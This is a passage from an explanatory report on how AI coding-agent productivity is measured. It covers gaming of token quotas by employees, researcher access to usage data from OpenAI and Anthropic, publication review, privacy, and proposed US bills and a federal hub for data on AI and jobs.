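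Wasted tokens can make AI look more or less productive than it is, depending on who wastes them. Suppose one developer needs $70 of tokens a month and merges 5 pull requests, while another needs $270 and merges 7. The second developer spends $200 more and merges 2 more pull requests, so each extra one costs $100. If the first developer wastes $100 to reach a $170 minimum, the gap in spending shrinks to $100. Each extra pull request then seems to cost only $50, and AI looks more productive than it is. If instead the second developer wastes $200 to climb a leaderboard, the gap grows to $400, each extra pull request seems to cost $200, and AI looks less productive than it is.

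The same problem could affect the study of Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents, which counted the days engineers used one. Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January 2026, the month the rollout began. An engineer who opened an agent only to register activity would have added a day of use but no pull requests, which would tend to make the agents look less helpful.

### The case for a mandate

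Employers have a reasonable argument for pushing people to try a new tool. Luria, who criticized Amazon's incentives, also thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive. At the medical-device company, the share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8% at the end of March to 46% at the end of April and 59.1% at the end of June.

Given the timing, the mandate probably caused most of this rise, but it applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. Even with the threat of fines, about 41% of employees had not sent a query by the end of June. First-time use also rose briefly when branches switched to the lower target, so the original quota may have discouraged some people.

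First use doesn't mean people found the assistant worth using, either. Under the lower target, a quarter of nonzero monthly totals exceeded 110, while only 5% exceeded 220 under the old target. This suggests some people used it by choice. The company never removed the quota, so the data can't show how many would have continued without it.

Shopify's experience offers modest support for encouraging AI use early. The company built a token leaderboard in 2025, when AI tools were less capable and developers needed more persuading to try them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users about what they were building, so anyone who was purely wasting tokens would have been embarrassed. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also cuts off a person's access when their daily spending jumps, until they confirm the jump was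 deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and faults in Shopify's own systems.

### Measures that are harder to inflate

An employer can make padding harder by checking what employees ask instead of how much they ask. Excluding repeated and off-task queries would have cut the medical-device company's count by almost a third. But once employees know the rule, they can reword old questions or ask plausible ones about company products. Reading every query also intrudes on employees' privacy.

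Tests for bunching need less personal information because they use only monthly totals. They work when a quota gives people a fixed number to aim for. They would have missed most gaming at Meta, where employees tried to rank as high as possible, and would work poorly at Salesforce, where the average that people aimed for kept changing.

Thawar has found it more informative to look at which developers have the highest cost per token, since they were often doing complex work. This ranking would be no safer as a target, because developers could climb it by using the most expensive model for simple jobs.

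Amazon has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Deploying code takes more effort than sending a prompt, and other people or automated tests may stop a bad change. Engineers could still split one change into several deployments, as they could split pull requests at the company that set a target for merging them.

Business results such as sales or customer-reported faults are harder for employees to control or to fake with an agent. But Gong and colleagues cite earlier research that found workers shifting the timing of results around fiscal deadlines. Results also take longer to arrive and have many causes besides AI. Terkowitz says this is why Amazon turned to counts of tokens and code changes.

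## How outside researchers get access to usage data

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from records that companies own. To study whether people who use OpenAI's Codex finish more work, an economist needs OpenAI's permission to see who used it, and usually an employer's permission to see what they finished. The terms of access affect which questions economists can study, who can check the answers, and possibly which answers the public sees.

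### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to apply to its Economic Research Exchange, a program for studying AI's economic effects with data on the use of OpenAI's products. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each selected project:

- a single grant of $25,000 for the lead researchers
- $7,500 a month for a research assistant or contractor
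- approved usage data, under a nondisclosure agreement
- help from OpenAI with planning, data approvals, review and publicity

If the monthly payment lasts as long as the project, a two-month study gets $40,000 and a twelve-month study gets $115,000. These amounts are modest by the standards of AI companies, and the data probably attract researchers more than the money does.

OpenAI says it will never share conversations, so researchers might get weekly counts of Codex sessions but couldn't read a session to check whether a classifier had labeled it correctly. On the application form, OpenAI asks whether a project needs data from ChatGPT, Codex or the API, how detailed the data must be, and whether the researchers want to link the data to outside records. An economist could at least propose linking Codex use to an employer's merged pull requests.

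OpenAI requires outside researchers or their assistants to do the analysis themselves, and it may first test the technical skills of whoever will do it. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers designed the studies, but the company collected the data. Someone who works directly with the records has a better chance of noticing problems, such as a jump in sessions caused by a change in logging.

OpenAI chooses the projects, partly by how well they fit its economists' priorities, and favors applicants with a publication record in the field or unique data of their own. The priorities include some potentially uncomfortable subjects, such as job displacement, people who don't benefit from AI, and firms' dependence on AI platforms. By August 5, OpenAI had named 14 researchers or teams, 19 people in all:

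| Researchers | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Andres Algaba | Vrije Universiteit Brussel |
| Antonin Bergeaud | HEC Paris |
| Daniel Björkegren | Columbia |
| Valentina González-Rostani | University of Southern California |
| Anders Humlum | Chicago |
| Balázs Kovács | Yale |
| Edward Miguel | UC Berkeley |
| Kadeem Noray, Alexander Cline, Savannah Noray | Harvard, UC Irvine |
| Paul Novosad, Sam Asher | Dartmouth, Imperial |
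| Yechan Park | Harvard |
| Ricardo Perez-Truglia, Zoe Cullen | UCLA, Harvard |
| Germán Reyes | Middlebury |
| Yasuhiro Tamba | Seinan Gakuin |
| Felix Tintelnot, Federico Huneeus | Duke |

### Review before publication

OpenAI (2026) says the Exchange's goal is "credible, independent evidence". Researchers keep control of study design and analysis, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication with the company. OpenAI gives four purposes for this review: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last is the most open to interpretation, since a company could want more context around any bad result, with or without good reason. The request for proposals doesn't specify a deadline for the review or who settles disagreements, though the signed contracts may.

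Review can bias the published evidence even if every study is honest and nobody alters a number. Suppose 14 studies each estimate an effect that is really zero, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the studies with negative estimates stay in review indefinitely, the published estimates will average a gain of about 4 points.

Naming the researchers is a partial safeguard, because readers can notice if one of the 14 never publishes anything. But each project needs only one written output, which can be a memo. OpenAI gives a "design lock", the point at which researchers fix their methods, as an example of a milestone. Publishing the locked designs would let readers check whether the researchers reported what they set out to measure.

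### What outsiders can recompute from published totals

Anthropic publishes data from its Economic Index that anyone can download and use without its approval. For *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo matched Anthropic's scores for 321 occupations with wage and employment data from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations with high scores, with no detectable effect on employment.

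A skeptic can repeat that analysis with a different cutoff for a high score, a different starting year or different wage data without asking Anthropic, but can't recompute the scores without the underlying conversations. Anthropic published its first index in 2025, so the scores also can't show which occupations were already using Claude in 2023.

Occupation scores based on chat logs may be inaccurate. Bick and colleagues compared measures based on AI companies' chat logs with their own survey of workers, and found that the log-based measures put too many chats into generic activities shared by many occupations. For example, if a nurse asks Claude to tidy up a shift report, a classifier might record only that someone edited a document, which would raise the scores of every occupation that edits documents. Outside researchers can recognize that this might happen, but they can't reclassify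 the chats.

OpenAI's public dataset, Signals, is less useful for studying coding agents. It covers individual ChatGPT accounts and excludes both enterprise accounts and Codex (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). OpenAI has a separate series on organizations, Enterprise Signals. Anyone may reuse and adapt the Signals data with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026).

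According to its guide to the first version, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month and released only shares and rankings. The files show whether technical help made up a larger share of messages in one month than in another, but not whether people sent more messages asking for it. Researchers also can't isolate programming by topic, because OpenAI combines it with data analysis and mathematical calculation. The rankings are even less informative, because they don't show whether the top country uses ChatGPT 1% more per person than the second or twice as much.

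Small groups are hard to measure. If 15% of the sampled messages came from the United States, a state with 0.2% of the US population would supply about 360 messages in a year. A topic with a true share of 10% could then easily appear as anything from 7% to 13%.

OpenAI adds further random error on purpose, using a method called differential privacy. The aim is to make the published figures almost as likely whether or not any particular message was in the data. For any possible set of published figures, the method guarantees:

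(probability with the message) ≤ *e*^*ε* × (probability without it) + *δ*

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but requires more noise. OpenAI set *ε* to 2, so adding or removing one message can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny allowance *δ*. The guarantee applies to single messages, so it is weaker for a person who sent hundreds of them.

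### The terms behind published studies

The studies of Microsoft's engineers, Jellyfish's customers, GitHub developers, and the company that set a target for pull requests all used private records, but the terms of access differed.

| Study | Terms of access | Who could repeat it with the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | The authors work for Microsoft | Microsoft, or people it admits |
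| Chen and Stratton | Jellyfish reviewed the paper only for proprietary information | Jellyfish, or people it admits |
| He and colleagues | The company stays anonymous and took no part in the analysis | Only people the company admits, and outsiders don't know which company to ask |
| Demirer and colleagues | Microsoft supplied Copilot records, and two authors are its paid consultants | Anyone, for much of the Claude Code analysis; Microsoft's permission is needed for Copilot |

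Employees have the best access but are least free to publish a result their employer dislikes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could see who had a Claude Code license, which an outsider might never have found out. They reported no explicit pressure, but an employer can discourage an unwelcome paper without formally vetoing it, and readers would not know about it.

Jellyfish's limited review gave Chen and Stratton more freedom, and they could publish their finding of slower code reviews even though it conflicted with the company's publicity. But Jellyfish also stands to gain from that finding, so this is only weak evidence that it would accept unfavorable findings. Researchers who hope to use a company's data again also have a reason to avoid offending it, whatever their contract allows.

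Anonymity probably makes unwelcome results easier to publish. He et al. could report the decline in human review without embarrassing a named company in front of its customers. But anonymity also prevents anyone from comparing the study with the company's later outages, layoffs or financial results.

Demirer's team relied partly on public data, which makes their work easier to check. Another group could collect the GitHub histories of developers who added a CLAUDE.md file and test whether their releases rose. Checking the results for Copilot's agent inside the code editor would require Microsoft's records.

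Researchers who can't share their data can still share their code. A bank that has logs from its own engineers could run the regressions from He's study on them and see whether it gets a similar result. That would test whether the finding applies elsewhere, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the original records.

### Why companies restrict access

A coding agent's transcripts can contain a customer's source code, passwords and descriptions of unreleased products. Even with the text removed, a sudden rise in one team's token use could reveal to a competitor that a launch is near, and a vendor's totals by model would show how well each model sells. A *Policy Backgrounder* from the Conference Board, a business research group, advises companies considering sharing data with the government to involve their legal, personnel, privacy and technology staff.

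The vendor may also lack the right to share usage records, or may not have kept them. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the vendor doesn't keep their prompts, so researchers can't get that data later even with strong privacy safeguards. If banks and hospitals are more likely to insist on such terms, studies based on stored transcripts will underrepresent them.

Employees also have reason to want access restricted, because records of who used an agent and for how long can be used to monitor them, as token leaderboards have shown. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over systems that can monitor behavior or performance. An employer that collected logs to manage licenses may therefore need a new agreement before it shares the logs with an economist.

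Removing names may not be enough to protect programmers' privacy, because many of them also work in public. Suppose a dataset identifies each developer only by a random number but lists their daily commits to public projects. Someone could look for a GitHub account with the same pattern, such as 3 commits on Monday, none on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday. A few weeks of data might be enough to find a unique match, which would expose the developer's private use of the agent. Weekly or monthly totals are safer, but they make it harder to tell whether output rose before or after someone started using AI.

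### Proposals for better data

In September 2025, 42 economists and policy experts, including four winners of the Nobel prize in economics and former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen, wrote to the US labor secretary to ask for better data on AI and jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025) requests improvements to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, including a larger sample, a higher response rate and a supplement on AI, but it does not request AI companies' logs.

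Two of the signatories have also worked with OpenAI's data or its economists. David Deming co-wrote Signals, and Avinash Collis is a part-time economist in residence at OpenAI. The experts who might judge vendors' data therefore overlap with those who have access to it, though this doesn't make the two signatories' views on federal surveys less credible.

In December 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* proposed that the Labor Department obtain anonymized usage statistics from AI developers, and pay and hiring data from firms such as LinkedIn and the payroll company ADP. A secure federal hub would link the two kinds of data by occupation, and independent experts would publish regular analyses and forecasts.

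In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag prefers to build on records the government already has. States collect workers' earnings from employers to run unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines these records into quarterly statistics. Goldschlag would add each worker's occupation and match the records to a list of businesses that buy AI services. The statistics appear after about three quarters, so Goldschlag argues that the government wouldn't need payroll companies to get timely data on workers.

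Goldschlag's approach has the better denominator, because unemployment insurance covers most employees, while ADP's data cover only its customers' staff. It could also continue if a company stopped sharing data. But the three-quarter delay is long for this field. If a new agent came out in January, the statistics for that quarter might not appear until the end of the year, after several newer models had come out. Most states would also have to start collecting data on occupations, as Washington State has, or the Census Bureau would have to get them from tax returns.

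Neither approach would by itself show whether coding agents raise productivity. Payroll records cover jobs and pay but not the software produced. If a firm buys Claude Code and its programmers' pay rises, the agent may have made them more productive, or the firm may have been growing and had more money for both. Researchers would still need a credible comparison group, and ideally a measure of output.

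Matching could also go wrong when a firm buys an agent in one place and uses it in another. If a bank bought an agent through its New York headquarters for programmers in Ohio, statisticians would have to decide whether to assign the use to New York, Ohio or the whole bank. Goldschlag warns that industry codes have the same problem, because they describe individual workplaces while AI companies usually know only the firm that pays. He doubts that the companies could assign these codes without the government's help.

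Secure research centers could make studies easier to replicate. In existing federal centers, approved researchers analyze confidential records in a controlled setting, and officials check the results before release. A second team can apply to use the same records without depending on the goodwill of the company that supplied them. But these centers slow research, take up staff time and favor researchers with the patience and funding to apply. A center for AI usage data would also put sensitive information about AI use, jobs and pay in one place, where a breach could do more harm.

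Common definitions would cost less and could help sooner. Goldschlag recommends a standard method for turning AI companies' usage data into measures of workers' tasks. For coding agents, vendors could also agree on whether a scheduled overnight job counts as a session, and whether one person running three agents counts as one active user or three. These definitions would need regular updates as the products changed, and each update could make new figures hard to compare with old ones, as the Census Bureau's new question did in 2025.

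### Bills and the federal hub

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* on April 30, and the Senate referred it to committee. Under the bill, AI companies and their business customers could choose to give the Labor Department aggregate data on AI use by type of task, such as coding, and by place and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would publish combined figures without identifying who supplied them.

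*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of the bill. Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not treat a company less favorably for refusing. Participating companies could not submit performance data about a particular employer or anything their contracts protect. These limits would protect customers but exclude much of the information needed to compare AI use with output.

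Voluntary reporting could also create false trends. Suppose two companies have the same amount of traffic, and coding makes up 10% of the first company's traffic and 50% of the second's. If only the first reports this year and both report next year, coding's share of the reported data will rise from 10% to 30%, even if nobody changes how they use AI. The department could correct for this, but outsiders couldn't check the correction because the published figures would not identify the companies. The Conference Board also says that firms with sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to share data.

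An earlier bill, described in Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), would require major companies and federal agencies to report how AI affects their workforces. According to the Conference Board's summary, the reports would cover layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining "substantially due" to AI. Compulsory reporting avoids relying on companies that volunteer data, but it asks employers to judge causes. If a firm adopts an agent, loses a large customer and dismisses 50 programmers, its managers may not know how many of those jobs the agent replaced, and they may prefer the explanation that sounds better to investors.

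A third bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require the collection of AI adoption data and the disclosure of AI-related layoffs. It had not become law by February 2026, according to *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. In the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, Congress only encourages the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including jobs lost and created. The statement is quoted in a letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

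The Labor Department is already seeking data without a new reporting law. Its acting secretary, Keith Sonderling, said in August that it had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He said the companies sharing data included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and promised to make the findings public. Publishing the findings would not by itself give researchers the underlying records. Trust may also be a problem, because President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging data.

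The data are meant for the U.S. Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub, which will combine public and private records to study AI adoption, productivity and demand for skills. Its 41 founding partners include Microsoft, LinkedIn, the payroll and personnel software companies Workday and UKG, and Ramp, which tracks business spending. Researchers could compare AI purchases with hiring if the partners share records detailed enough to link. But Anthropic and Cursor, two of the main sellers of coding agents, aren't founding partners, so the hub may lack direct usage data from them.
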